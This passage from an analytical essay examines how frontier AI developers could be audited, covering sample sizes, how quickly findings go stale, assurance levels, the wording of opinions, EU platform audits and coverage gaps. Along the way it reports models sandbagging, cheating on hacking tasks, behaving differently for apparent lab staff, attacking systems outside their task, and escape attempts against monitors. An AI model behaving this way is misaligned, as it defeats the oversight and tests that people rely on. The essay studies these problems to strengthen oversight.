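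This calculation assumes that the 25 instances are a random sample from a much larger number, that the control either worked or failed in each, and that the practitioner can always tell which. If the control fails at a rate *p*, the chance that all 25 instances pass is (1 − *p*)^25. That chance is 5 percent when *p* is about 11 percent, so a clean sample of 25 rules out only failure rates above about 11 percent, at 95 percent confidence. The limit drops to about 5 percent with 60 clean instances, and rises to almost 18 percent if one of the 25 fails.

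A control that fails one time in ten can still be reported as "no exceptions noted" after a sample is tested. Practitioners also rely on other evidence, such as the settings of the access system. But few readers of a results table would guess that the sample can miss a failure rate that high.

The arithmetic is less comfortable still when failures are rare. Suppose Company D carried out 400 training runs during the period and its monitoring missed three of them. A random sample of 25 leaves out 375 runs, and the chance that all three unmonitored runs are among those is

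375/400 × 374/399 × 373/398 ≈ 0.82.

The practitioner would find nothing wrong about 82 percent of the time. With a sample of 60, the practitioner would still miss all three about 61 percent of the time. To have a 95 percent chance of catching at least one, the practitioner would need to check 253 runs, well over half.

This hardly matters for routine controls. If a departed employee's account stays open for a few extra days, it usually does no harm, and other controls may detect any misuse. The reader needs to know whether the company mostly closes accounts on time, and a sample of 25 or 60 can establish that.

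Even if only three of 400 training runs went unmonitored, one of them could be the run in which the model broke into another company's network. The same failure rate, 0.75 percent, would be excellent for closing accounts. A random sample of 25 from the 141,006 test runs that Anthropic reviewed would almost certainly have missed every break-in. Serious failures are also unlikely to be spread evenly over the year. They may be more common on a new cluster or in the week before a launch, when people are in a hurry, and a simple random sample isn't weighted toward those weeks.

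A practitioner can often check every run instead of a sample. A short script can compare all 400 training runs with the monitoring records, and it would find all three gaps if both lists were complete. The practitioner could then spend the time saved on the riskiest weeks. This comparison can show whether the monitor was on, but not whether it would have recognized dangerous behavior.

Some of the most important controls may not be used during the period, which leaves no instances to test. For example, Company D might have a procedure for shutting down a model that escapes from its test environment, but may not need it in 2027. Practitioners are used to this, since the AICPA guide has a heading for controls that did not need to operate during the period. A practitioner could watch a drill, but a drill with a cooperative model is weak evidence of how the procedure would work in a real escape.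 The report should at least tell readers that the procedure was not tested by a real escape.

### Four models in seven weeks

On November 18, 2026, Google DeepMind released Gemini 4 Neon, its fourth model in seven weeks by the count of the independent tester Artificial Analysis. If a practitioner had tested Google's newest model in mid-September and delivered the report in late November, four newer models would already have been out. At that pace, a 12-month Type 2 period could include dozens of releases.

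Companies probably won't keep up this pace all year. Even so, by the time a yearly report reaches readers, the company will usually have replaced the model they are asking about. How useful the report is then depends on the kind of finding they want to use. The findings in this table are invented and assume that Company D starts using a new model in October.

| Finding for the period to September 30 | Value after the new model arrives |
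|---|---|
| The chief safety officer approved every sampled model before internal use | Good evidence about the next approval, if the rule and the people stay the same |
| Only named staff could copy the weights | Still good if Company D keeps the new weights in the same storage |
| The monitor caught 48 of 50 staged attempts to leave the test environment | Doubtful, because the new model may try methods that the old one couldn't |
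| The filter blocked 95 percent of a fair set of pathogen prompts | Almost none until someone repeats the test |

Findings about company-wide procedures stay valid longest because they don't depend on which model the company has. If managers have followed a rule for the last ten models, they will probably follow it for the eleventh. Findings from tests of one model's behavior go out of date soonest. The monitor is harder to classify because it is the company's own control and may not have changed, but how well it works depends on the model it is watching. A practitioner who treats it as a procedure will rely on the finding for too long.

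Test methods can go out of date, as test results do. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* describes work by Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, which found in August 2026 that frontier models behave somewhat differently depending on who the user appears to be. The effects were small on average, but the models tended to give more cautious answers to people who worked at AI labs. Evaluators could sometimes see this happening in older models, whose written reasoning mentioned that they had recognized the person. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, says this is no longer visible in newer models. An evaluator who checked for the problem by reading the reasoning would therefore need a different method for the newer models.

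Findings about a company's own systems can also go out of date when the company changes those systems. METR's review of how OpenAI monitors its internal AI agents, *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026), described the monitoring system as of July 21 but was published on October 22. A week later, OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) reported wider coverage.

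### Keeping the conclusion current

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which introduced AI Assurance Levels, argues that auditors should examine each part of a company as often as it changes. Governance, safety culture and security would get a deep assessment once or twice a year. Training runs, releases and incidents would each trigger a review, and software would continuously monitor what changes fastest, such as API behavior. Each of these three approaches has a rough counterpart in existing practice or current proposals, and each has drawbacks.

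**Yearly surveillance** comes with ISO certification. Under its *AI Management System Certification Service Terms* (2026), the certification company UL schedules surveillance every year after the initial certificate, and more often if the standard requires it or if risks or material changes to the management system justify it. The customer has to provide evidence that its controls are still effective. UL charges for this separately, but it is probably the cheapest of the remedies because the auditors already know the company.

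Its weakness is that UL refers to changes to the management system, and Company D could replace its large model without changing any policy. Readers would also learn little about the new model from a visit, because ISO/IEC 42001, as Sensiba points out, "does not measure whether a particular agent's safeguards actually work".

**Quarterly retesting** under AIUC-1 does involve the AI system itself. The certificate lasts 12 months, but a company must undergo technical testing at least every three months to keep it, according to *AIUC-1 Certification*, a page by Fin, one of the certified companies. CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* lists what outside testers must cover each time, including harmful outputs, high-risk advice, deception and answers outside the agent's intended purpose. The Cloud Security Alliance estimates that the first certification takes most companies four to eight weeks. Desai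 (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, counts the retesting among the strengths of the AICPA's joint offering with AIUC, though her own firm sells such assessments.

Testing every three months is a big improvement on testing once a year, but Google's four models all came out within seven weeks, so they could have fallen between two tests. *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, by the security executive Lenny Zeltser, advises buyers to ask for the results of the most recent retest, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit. Zeltser worries more about incentives, because AIUC writes the standard, sells the insurance, runs the technical tests and issues the certificates.

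A **re-examination triggered by a new model** avoids the problem of relying on fixed dates. Brundage and colleagues want each certification to list its conditions, such as the model version, the safety settings and how customers access the model, and to lapse when one of them changes materially. They point to aviation, where an organization must seek an amendment to its approval if changes mean it no longer meets the requirements.

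This is the best fit for dangerous capabilities, but it could be very expensive. If every review took as long as a first AIUC-1 assessment, a company releasing at Google's autumn pace would have several under way at once and would have to delay its releases or rush its auditors. Most companies would want to narrow the trigger. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that there is no agreement yet on how large a change in capability should require a new review, and they warn auditors against overreacting to small ones. A developer could exploit this uncertainty by improving a model in many steps, each too small to trigger a review.

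The trigger also has to come early enough. If Company D's practitioner waits for a public release, researchers may already have used the model for months. Company D could tie the trigger to first internal use and define it by criteria that are hard to dispute: a training run above a certain size, a score above a certain level on the company's hacking tests, or a decision to give the model internet access. The practitioner would then check the cluster's logs for models that should have triggered a review but didn't.

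**Continuous monitoring** would catch small changes as well. Software could compare Company D's live settings with those the practitioner examined, and raise an alert if someone loosened the filter. Brundage and colleagues say this needs investment in automated monitoring. It would also give outsiders a permanent route into some of the company's most sensitive systems. Continuous monitoring works for things a computer can check, such as whether a filter is on. Steinhardt objects that having people review a sample of everyday AI conversations "doesn't let you anticipate new problems before they happen", and the same applies to much continuous monitoring. Somebody also has to act on the alerts. If the practitioner's staff do that every day, they start to become one of the company's controls, and it is hard to see how their firm could then give an independent opinion on whether the monitoring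 works.

Continuous coverage can come from people instead of software. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside frontier companies, with access at Anthropic comparable to that of its own risk teams. They would hear about a new model long before a visiting auditor did. Krywko quotes Lilian Edwards, an emerita law professor at Newcastle University, who calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Maurice Chiodo of the University of Cambridge, who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, expects that auditors who had a desk at the company and were invited to Friday drinks would find it hard to criticize people who had almost become their friends. Rotating the evaluators every few months might help, but each newcomer would need time to learn the systems.

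Company D can't afford all of this and doesn't need it for every control. It would probably do best with a yearly Type 2 report on its procedures and a smaller review, before first internal use, of each model that is clearly more capable than the last. An automatic comparison of training runs with monitoring records would add little to the cost. The practitioner should also state how long each finding lasts, which costs almost nothing:

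> Our findings on approvals, access and incident response cover January 1 to September 30, 2027. Our findings on the filter apply only to version 4 of the large model, as configured on September 15, 2027. They stop applying if Company D changes either the model or its settings.

Readers still need to know when that happens. Company D could promise to post a dated notice beside the report within a few days of any such change, and the practitioner could check the next year whether it had done so. Copies that customers have downloaded won't include the notice, so anyone relying on one should ask Company D which version of the model is now running.

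## The evidence, the level of assurance and the wording of the opinion

Once the scope, criteria and dates are settled, Company D's management asserts, "We tested all models before internal deployment." Staff used 30 models between January 1 and September 30, 2027, counting each new version as a separate model. The practitioner has to find out whether the assertion is true, then word a conclusion no stronger than the evidence supports.

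### Four ways to check one claim

Practitioners rank their usual procedures roughly from weakest to strongest: asking staff, observing them at work, inspecting records, and repeating the control themselves. Company D's assertion could be false because the company missed a model, tested one badly, or tested one only after researchers had started using it.

**Asking** is quick, but practitioners can't normally conclude from interviews alone that a control worked. The head of the testing team may honestly say that no model reaches researchers untested, without knowing that another team started using an untested version over a weekend. Interviews are more useful for finding out where to look, for instance by asking a junior researcher when the rule last got in the way.

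**Observing** means watching the testers question a new model about growing pathogens. The practitioner learns that the team has working tools and knows how to use them. But people tend to follow the rules when an auditor is present, and the practitioner has seen only one model tested on one afternoon.

**Inspecting records** is the best way to find a missed model or a late test. The practitioner compares the research cluster's log of first use, which is also used to check the approval rule, with the dates on the test files. A log that the cluster writes automatically and researchers can't edit is much better evidence than a spreadsheet that the testing team fills in at the end of the month. Even if all the dates are in order, they don't show whether the tests were any good.

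For that, the practitioner has to **repeat the test**. Suppose Company D recorded that a model gave dangerous answers to 12 of 100 questions. The practitioner runs the same questions on the saved model and gets 41 dangerous answers. Either the original testers did something wrong or somebody changed the result. Repeating the test is the strongest of the four procedures, but it can't establish when Company D ran its own test, so the practitioner still needs the logs. It also takes computing power, a saved copy of the model and people who can recognize a dangerous answer about pathogens.

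### The Delve allegations

All of this assumes that the records are genuine. Delve is a startup whose software helps companies pass security audits. In March 2026 an anonymous whistleblower alleged that it fabricated evidence, wrote conclusions on behalf of auditors who rubber-stamped them, and told clients they had met every requirement while skipping major ones (DeepDelver, 2026, *Delve*).

The Delve allegations concern the kinds of evidence a SOC 2 practitioner relies on. According to IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), they include conclusions written before the observation period had ended, and controls marked as effective with no evidence of access reviews, logging or incident-response tests. Coalfire, a security firm, adds that clients allegedly received notes of board meetings that never took place. According to WeMoral's *Delve sold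 fake compliance then called the whistleblower a hacker*, 493 of 494 leaked reports were nearly identical and shared the same typo.

Delve denied the claims. It said that it doesn't issue compliance reports, that independent auditors are responsible for the final opinions, and that the allegedly pre-filled evidence consisted of standard templates. Its chief executive called the source a hacker. The startup investor Y Combinator cut ties with the company, as Captain Compliance's *The Delve Scandal* also reports, and a class action followed. Neither event is an official finding that the allegations are true.

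The similarity of the reports is weaker evidence than it sounds. Accountants use standard wording, and small startups that run the same software in the same cloud will have many of the same controls. The alleged timing is much harder to explain, because nobody can honestly conclude in March that a control worked until June. The board notes matter for a similar reason, since notes of a meeting that nobody held are false evidence, unlike a blank template for recording one.

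Delve is right that whoever signs the opinion is responsible for it. If the allegations are true, the auditors are therefore at least as culpable as the software company. A practitioner might have exposed the fake by asking two directors what they discussed at the meeting.

A frontier developer could produce false records even more easily, because its own model could write a year of convincing meeting notes in an afternoon. Company D's practitioner should therefore take important records directly from the systems that create them, instead of accepting a folder the company has prepared.

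### Three kinds of engagement and their sentences

The type of engagement determines how much of this work the practitioner does and which sentence appears at the end. For Company D's assertion, the choices would look like this:

| Engagement | Typical work | The sentence it produces |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable assurance | Inspecting records, repeating some tests, looking for models missing from the list | "In our opinion, Company D tested all models before internal deployment, in all material respects." |
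| Limited assurance | Mostly interviews and a check on whether the company's figures make sense | "Nothing came to our attention that causes us to believe that Company D failed to test its models before internal deployment, in any material respect." |
| Agreed-upon procedures | Only the steps that the client and practitioner have agreed on | "We compared 30 test dates with 30 dates of first use. In 29 cases, the test came first." |

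The limited-assurance sentence is deliberately awkward. The practitioner says only that they found no sign that Company D failed to test its models, not that it tested them. How much assurance this gives depends on how thoroughly the practitioner looked. Under the international standard, ISAE 3000, the work can range from slightly more than a token effort to slightly less than a full examination. Readers have to check the summary of procedures to see how much the practitioner did.

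American accountants can't give limited assurance on most of what matters at an AI developer, because their standards bar them from giving it on internal controls or on compliance with a law. For these, they would have to do a full examination or use agreed-upon procedures.

An agreed-upon procedures report contains no conclusion. The practitioner reports facts, and readers decide whether 29 out of 30 is good enough and whether comparing dates was the right test. This could be a sensible first engagement under the White House accord, since practitioners can do it before anyone has agreed on criteria for a good result. But a company can propose procedures it already knows it will pass.

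### Clean, qualified and adverse opinions

An unqualified opinion, often called a clean opinion, contains no reservations. A practitioner who has reservations chooses another type of opinion based on whether the problem is a failure or missing evidence, and on how widespread it is.

| | The problem affects part of the subject | The problem affects the subject as a whole |
|---|---|---|
| The practitioner found a material failure | **Qualified opinion:** Company D tested its models in time, except for two that researchers used early | **Adverse opinion:** Company D did not test its models before internal deployment |
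| The practitioner couldn't get enough evidence | **Qualified opinion:** Company D tested its models in time, except that the April logs are missing | **Disclaimer:** the practitioner gives no opinion, because the logs are missing for most of the period |

An adverse opinion means that the company broke its rule, while a disclaimer means only that the practitioner couldn't find out whether it did. A company with something to hide would usually prefer a disclaimer, so practitioners need to be suspicious when records go missing. Brundage and colleagues want auditors of frontier developers to draw adverse inferences when a company refuses access without a good reason, which would make withholding the logs less attractive.

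All four outcomes depend on whether the problem is material. If two early uses out of 30 are immaterial, the opinion stays clean and the two models appear only in the test results.

### What happened when the EU required audits of large platforms

The European Union already requires large technology companies to obtain opinions like these. Article 37 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online services, requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit every year. The auditor must reach a separate conclusion on each obligation, with a reasonable level of assurance.

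Each conclusion is "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". "Positive with comments" is milder than a qualified opinion, because under the European Commission's rules the company has still complied. The comments are either remarks on the benchmarks the company supplied or recommended improvements that don't substantively affect the conclusion. A single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative.

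KPMG, which also audits platforms under the Act, compared the second-round reports on 23 services, most of them published in late 2025. In its *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026), 79 percent of the conclusions on individual obligations are positive, 15 percent positive with comments and 6 percent negative. A year earlier, the shares were 72, 17 and 11 percent. These percentages are only a rough measure of improvement, because the second round included four services audited for the first time and the figures exclude obligations on which the auditor reached no conclusion.

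The overall opinions look far worse, with 19 of the 23 services receiving a negative one. Only the adult site Stripchat got a fully positive opinion, and only Snapchat got "positive with comments". The auditor of Facebook and Instagram gave no overall opinion for either service because the Commission was investigating so many of the same issues.

X, formerly Twitter, shows how confusing the result can be. Its auditor examined 75 requirements for the period from August 24, 2024 to June 30, 2025, at reasonable assurance. According to BDO's *X’s Digital Services Act (DSA) Report* (2025), the outcome was:

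- 51 conclusions that were positive or positive with comments
- no negative conclusions
- 14 requirements that BDO assessed only for design, because no occasion to apply them had come up
- 10 requirements on which BDO declined to conclude

The last group covered parts of the rules on handling reports of illegal content, manipulative design, assessing and reducing systemic risks, the public archive of advertisements, and researchers' access to data. The Commission had open proceedings against X on all ten, and BDO said it couldn't get enough documentation of the reasons and criteria behind them.

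BDO then called its overall opinion "Negative", added "Qualified" in parentheses, and wrote that it lacked the evidence to form a conclusion. In ordinary accounting terms, these are three different outcomes. The "Negative" label also fits poorly with the Commission's rules, because BDO had not reached a negative conclusion on any requirement. The auditor of Facebook and Instagram faced the same kind of obstacle and gave no overall opinion.

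An auditor can still read a company's own records while an investigation is open. DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025) reports that X's previous auditor, FTI Consulting, reached negative conclusions in the first round on areas the Commission was investigating, including systemic risk. In December 2025, three months after the date of BDO's report, the Commission fined X €120 million for poor advertising transparency and for misleading users with its verification badges. Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* calls this the first fine under the Act. BDO had declined to conclude on the two areas these breaches fall under, advertising transparency and manipulative design.

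Stripchat's results are the opposite of X's. Every conclusion was positive, with no comments and no undecided obligations. Wikipedia had no negative conclusions in the first round and the highest share of negative conclusions in the second. This doesn't mean Stripchat is better run than Wikipedia, because the auditors differed and the companies supplied their own benchmarks. BDO warned that different but acceptable benchmarks can produce materially different results.

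Missing evidence was a problem even where there was no investigation. The auditor of Zalando, an online fashion store, reached no conclusion on many obligations because it had too little evidence. KPMG also found that Zalando's controls were never good enough to support an opinion by themselves, so the auditor had to test the outcomes directly. The same could easily happen at an AI developer that has sensible practices but keeps poor records.

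Some auditors did reach conclusions on the harder obligations. Google's *DSA Audit Implementation Report* (2025) includes its auditor's recommendations on how the company assesses systemic risk. The third round of reports was still incomplete on December 1, 2026, but in one of them FTI rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) reports that Pornhub had again refused to introduce age checks across its site, despite the earlier adverse finding, and that FTI rejected its reasons.

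OpenAI, a frontier developer, will soon get one of these reports. The Commission has designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine, and OpenAI has until the end of December 2026 to meet the extra duties, according to Telecompaper's *ChatGPT, Roblox, Reddit designated under EU's Digital Services Act*. Those duties include independent audits, which Rijo (2026) describes in *Explaining VLOP*. Services designated in 2024 published their first audit reports in late 2025, so ChatGPT's will probably appear in late 2027 or early 2028. The report will cover matters such as illegal content and the protection of minors, but not how OpenAI stores its weights or uses unreleased models.

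### What counts as material when people could die

Practitioners auditing company accounts often start with a percentage, such as 5 percent of profit before tax, and treat smaller errors as immaterial unless the nature of an error makes it important. One untested model out of 30 is 3.3 percent, so under a 5 percent rule the practitioner could ignore it, even if it was the most capable model Company D had ever trained and accounted for most of the danger.

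Accountants already make exceptions that would help here. They treat some errors as material because of their nature, so a small theft by the chief executive can matter more than a large typing mistake. They can also drop the threshold. When BDO tested X's duty to give authorities a point of contact, it noted that "no materiality has been applied in our testing", since a company either has a point of contact or doesn't. Company D's practitioner could treat the testing rule the same way.

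Auditors of American public companies also judge a weakness in financial controls by the error it could let through, whether or not an error has happened. By the same standard, an AI company's failure to test a model would count against it even if the model did no harm. But these auditors look for a "reasonable possibility" of a material error, and that threshold is too high for catastrophes. If a weak control creates a one-in-a-thousand chance that 10,000 people die, the expected toll is ten deaths, but most people wouldn't call that chance a reasonable possibility.

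The threshold should fall as the possible harm grows, and it is more practical to base it on things the practitioner can observe than on estimates of risk. Nobody can estimate these chances well, and a practitioner who put a number on the risk of a pandemic would mostly be guessing. For example, any internal use of a model clearly more capable than the last one, before its tests are complete, could be material, however short. A delay of a day or two might not be material for a small variation on a model already in use.

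Treating every safety failure as material would go too far, because readers of an AI report would learn little from an opinion that was always adverse. In the DSA audits, for example, one negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative, so 83 percent of services received the same negative verdict, whether they had failed one obligation or many.

Zero tolerance for failures probably makes sense for a handful of controls, such as testing before first use, access to the weights and the isolation of dangerous tests. The practitioner should name these controls in the engagement letter, before anyone knows the results. The board committee should agree to the list, because an audit firm has no special authority to decide how large a risk of mass death is acceptable.

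### The four AI Assurance Levels

Reasonable and limited assurance weren't designed for companies that might deliberately hide a training run. The AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which Brundage and colleagues proposed in January 2026, grade an audit partly by how much the auditor takes on trust.

| Level | Duration | Access | What the auditor takes on trust | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of one system, with safety filters on or off, and a little internal information | Most of what the company tells the auditor | No glaring problems in the system examined; the auditor can't detect deliberate concealment |
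| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Partial access to the inside of key systems, internal documents, computing records and interviews across the company | That the sampled areas are typical and the company isn't actively deceiving the auditor | The auditor can detect negligence, cherry-picked results and gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to all models, continuous monitoring and authority to examine anything | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | The conclusion is very likely to be true, and most concealment would come to light |
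| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Checks on the hardware, tamper-evident logs, surprise inspections and several independent teams | Almost nothing, even if the company is trying hard to cheat | Strong enough to verify a treaty, though a completely new evasion technique could still succeed |

The evidence for Company D's assertion about testing all its models would differ at each level. At AAL-1, the auditor would test one system and largely accept the company's account of the others. At AAL-2, the auditor would repeat a sample of the company's tests and compare its release records with its policy, but could still miss an undisclosed model. The auditor would have solid evidence for the word "all" only at AAL-3, where it accounts for the company's computing power and can rule out large hidden training runs.

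The scale doesn't correspond exactly to accountants' levels of assurance. AAL-1 resembles limited assurance, and the paper's example conclusion has the same negative form: the auditor "found no evidence" that a system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. AAL-2 is harder to place. A practitioner who gives reasonable assurance has to consider fraud as well as error, and BDO's report on X mentions both, but an auditor at AAL-2 assumes that the company isn't actively lying. Even so, the AAL-2 auditor would probably know far more about the models than an accounting firm that had signed a reasonable-assurance opinion on paperwork.

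Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for frontier AI in general because it matches the best current practice. Pilots have already taken place, and even a short test by outsiders is better evidence than a company's word. They concede that such engagements wouldn't qualify as audits in some other fields. For the developers closest to the state of the art, they recommend AAL-2 as a near-term goal because it covers the company as well as the system and relies mainly on evidence the auditor gathers directly. They suggest, for example, defining this group as companies that had produced a system within three months of the state of the art at some point in the previous year.

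They don't recommend the upper two levels yet because nobody can properly carry them out. In January they expected AAL-2 to be ready by mid-2026. AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only if serious investment began soon.

The case for outside audits rests partly on distrust of developers with strong reasons to cut corners, but neither recommended level can detect determined deception. The recommendation is still reasonable, because the alternatives for now are to have no audit or to have auditors claim more than they can deliver. However, an AAL-2 report should state prominently that the auditor assumed the company was honest.

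### Money, people and tools

The paper's very uncertain cost estimates are $300,000 to $600,000 for AAL-1, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for the higher levels. The fee is a weak objection for the developers that will face the Illinois audit, because $1 million is less than 0.2 percent of their yearly revenue. Taking up the time of scarce safety staff or delaying a release could easily cost them more.

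A better version of the objection is that careful companies would pay for audits while careless rivals saved the money and released sooner. Brundage and colleagues accept this, which is one reason they want wide participation. They also expect automation to lower some costs and good audits to help developers win customers and insurance, and they would reserve the expensive levels for the greatest risks. But they note that auditors may need to spend more on computing as the stakes rise, so the savings are uncertain.

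The shortage of auditors is harder to fix. One AAL-2 engagement might need specialists in biology, computer security, machine learning and corporate governance, and few firms employ all four. Brundage and colleagues propose that a lead auditor hire subcontractors or form a consortium, and that the field set up an accreditation program with several tiers. They also want legal protection for auditors who act in good faith. Subcontracting would make better use of existing experts but wouldn't add new ones, and accreditation could worsen the shortage at first by excluding weak firms. The researchers acknowledge that expanding the field quickly without lowering quality is one of the main challenges.

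Some of the tools aren't ready either. An auditor with deep access could leak a model's weights, so auditors need places where they can run tests but can't copy anything. OpenMined, which builds privacy software, has tried such a system with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, but only on small models that weren't in commercial use. The higher levels also need reliable ways to account for all of a company's computing. Brundage and colleagues say governments, philanthropists and developers should pay for research and start pilots now to make these levels possible. A developer can't yet buy an AAL-4 audit.

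Some of the paper's coauthors work for organizations that test models, certify products or insure AI, and would benefit from more auditing. This is a reason to be wary, particularly of the dates and cost estimates. It doesn't make the scale wrong, and the coauthors are candid about its limits.

### What independence rules can and can't prevent

Independence rules work well for conflicts that are easy to define, such as owning shares in the client or designing the controls under examination. They also forbid the worst of what DeepDelver described. Coalfire, which sells security assessments, says that writing conclusions before a client has described its business would violate the AICPA's independence requirements. But a firm can ignore the rule against rubber-stamping if nobody checks its work.

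The rules can't remove the practitioner's wish to keep the client. X changed auditors from FTI to BDO after FTI's critical first report. The criticism may not have been the reason, and BDO's overall opinion was also critical. But FTI had found violations of the systemic-risk rules, while BDO gave no conclusion on them. Other audit firms can see what happened, and their clients could leave too.

Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors disclose their financial ties to developers and work under standard terms that make it harder for developers to shop for a friendly firm. People who moved between developers and audit firms would have to wait before working on certain audits. At AAL-3, someone other than the audited company would have to pay for the audit. The paper also proposes a body to inspect the auditors, modeled on the regulator that oversees auditors of American public companies.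 Inspection seems the most useful of these remedies for a case like Delve's, because an inspector who saw hundreds of nearly identical reports would have good reason to ask for the evidence behind them.

Auditors also need to be competent as well as independent. An accountant with no ties to the industry might accept a useless set of pathogen questions because the file was complete and the dates were right. A biologist who had spent five years at a frontier developer would spot the problem, but might also have friends there, own its shares or hope to go back. Waiting periods and share sales reduce this conflict, but waiting periods also keep some of the best-qualified people off the audit for a while. A mixed team is probably the best compromise, with the accountant responsible for the evidence and the specialist for judging the tests.

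### Company D's opinion at two levels

Suppose that Company D did break its own rule once. Researchers used a new version of the large model for nine days before its biological tests were complete. A practitioner giving reasonable assurance might write:

> We examined whether, from January 1 to September 30, 2027, Company D completed the tests in its safety framework before staff first used each model. We compared the research cluster's logs with the test records for all 30 models and repeated the tests on six of them. Researchers used one model for nine days before its biological tests were complete. We consider any use before the tests are complete to be material. In our opinion, except for that model, Company D completed the required tests before first internal use, in all material respects.

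A practitioner giving limited assurance under the international standard might write this about the same nine months:

> We interviewed Company D's chief safety officer and four researchers and read the company's summary of its tests. We did not examine the research cluster's logs or repeat any tests. Based on this work, nothing came to our attention that causes us to believe that, from January 1 to September 30, 2027, Company D failed, in any material respect, to complete the tests in its safety framework before staff first used each model internally.

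The practitioners may both have done their jobs properly. The limited report is cheaper and contains no bad news, so the sales team would much rather show it to customers. But it looks better only because the practitioner never opened the logs. If the practitioner had interviewed a fifth researcher who mentioned the nine days, they would have had to look into them, even in a limited engagement, and the report might have changed.

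## Which risks of frontier AI fall outside these reports

Company D's practitioner found, with reasonable assurance, that staff had finished the required tests on 29 of 30 models before anyone used them. This opinion covers only whether the company ran its tests in time, not whether the 29 models were safe. A company can test a dangerous model on time, miss the danger and start using the model.

### When a procedure is evidence of safety

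Evidence that a company followed a procedure is evidence of safety only to the extent that the procedure reliably prevents or detects the hazard. For some hazards, procedures do this well. Suppose Company D's storage system blocks any copying of the weights until two people approve. If the practitioner finds that the block worked all year, readers have good evidence that no employee copied the weights alone through that system. Security specialists also have decades of break-ins to learn from, so they have a fair idea of which controls stop which attacks.

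The link is much weaker for tests of dangerous capabilities. Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance, before testing, that a new model could give a novice real help with a pathogen, and that the tests never fail a harmless model. If *p* is that chance and *s* is the share of dangerous models that the tests catch, the chance that a model is dangerous even though it passed is

*p*(1 − *s*) / [*p*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *p*)]

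If the tests catch 95 percent of dangerous models, the chance that a model that passes is dangerous is about 0.6 percent. If they catch 30 percent, it is about 7 percent, not much lower than before the test. In both cases, the practitioner would see the same test plan, dated result and signature.

Nobody knows *s* for frontier models. Evaluators can train a model to misbehave and check whether their tests catch it, but this gives only a rough idea of how well the tests would work on a more capable model with a problem nobody planted.

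Testers may fail to draw out everything a model can do, or the model may underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, so *s* may sometimes be low. The European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter*, part of the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, tells signatories to minimize both risks and to leave a safety margin in case their tests still understate what the model can do.

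The test can be faulty. ExploitGym is a set of hacking tasks that OpenAI gives its models to measure how dangerous they could be. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks had not been solved by any model, and the test's developers say some tasks may be impossible. OpenAI also found agents trying to cheat. Impossible tasks lower a model's score regardless of its ability, while successful cheating raises it. A practitioner could truthfully report that the company ran all 898 tasks and recorded the score correctly, and the score would still be a poor measure of hacking skill.

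Test results also depend on the setup. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to attack systems outside their task could fall more than a hundredfold when the models ran with the instructions and surrounding software used in its public products. A reassuring test result for a product is therefore weak evidence about how the same model behaves on a research cluster.

Evidence about procedures is more useful when it shows that a company didn't follow them. If the practitioner finds that Company D skipped its tests, readers know that the company had little basis for thinking its model was safe. Brundage and colleagues worry that frontier audits could turn into a "checkbox exercise", and they want auditors to choose the measurements themselves instead of validating the company's choices. That would help prevent companies from picking tests that make them look good, but the auditors would still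 rely on the same immature science.

### Eight risks and six instruments

The table below compares the reports and tests that a frontier developer is most likely to show outsiders. It assumes typical use, with SOC 2 reports and certificates for commercial products and a third-party evaluation of one model before its release. "Covered" means that the outside assessor has to gather evidence bearing directly on the risk. "Partly" means that the assessor examines only some of the risk, examines only the company's procedure for managing it, or examines it only if the company chooses to include it. The marks don't measure quality, so a risk can be "Covered" by a bad test.

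| Risk | SOC 2 Type 2 | ISO/IEC 42001 | AIUC-1 | Illinois audit | EU Code external evaluation | Third-party model evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of weights | Partly | Partly | Partly | Covered | Outside | Outside |
| Dangerous capabilities | Outside | Partly | Partly | Partly | Covered | Covered |
| Misaligned behavior | Outside | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Internal deployment | Outside | Partly | Outside | Covered | Outside | Partly |
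| Misuse by customers | Partly | Partly | Covered | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Published weights | Outside | Partly | Outside | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Harms spread over many small events | Outside | Partly | Partly | Outside | Partly | Outside |
| Hazards nobody has listed | Outside | Outside | Outside | Outside | Partly | Partly |

Several of these marks are open to argument.

Almost every row in the ISO/IEC 42001 column is marked "partly" because each company decides which risks to assess and which to accept. One could reasonably be stricter and mark most of these rows "outside." The last row is marked "outside" because a company can't select a control for a hazard it hasn't thought of.

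Illinois gets "covered" for theft but only "partly" for dangerous capabilities, although in both cases the auditor checks whether the company followed its own framework. The ratings differ because following access rules directly makes theft harder, while a company that follows its testing rules may still miss a dangerous capability.

The mark for theft also depends on the meaning of "unreleased". The Act requires the framework to describe how the company secures "unreleased model weights", which could mean the weights of models that the public can't use yet, or any weights that the company hasn't published. The second, broader reading makes more sense, because a thief who steals the weights of a model sold through an interface gets something no customer has. Under the narrower reading, the clause would stop covering Company D's large model on the day it went on sale.

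AIUC-1 counts as "covered" for misuse by customers because testers attack the certified agent every quarter. That coverage applies only to the agent. A customer who uses the same underlying model directly through an API is using a system the testers may never have examined.

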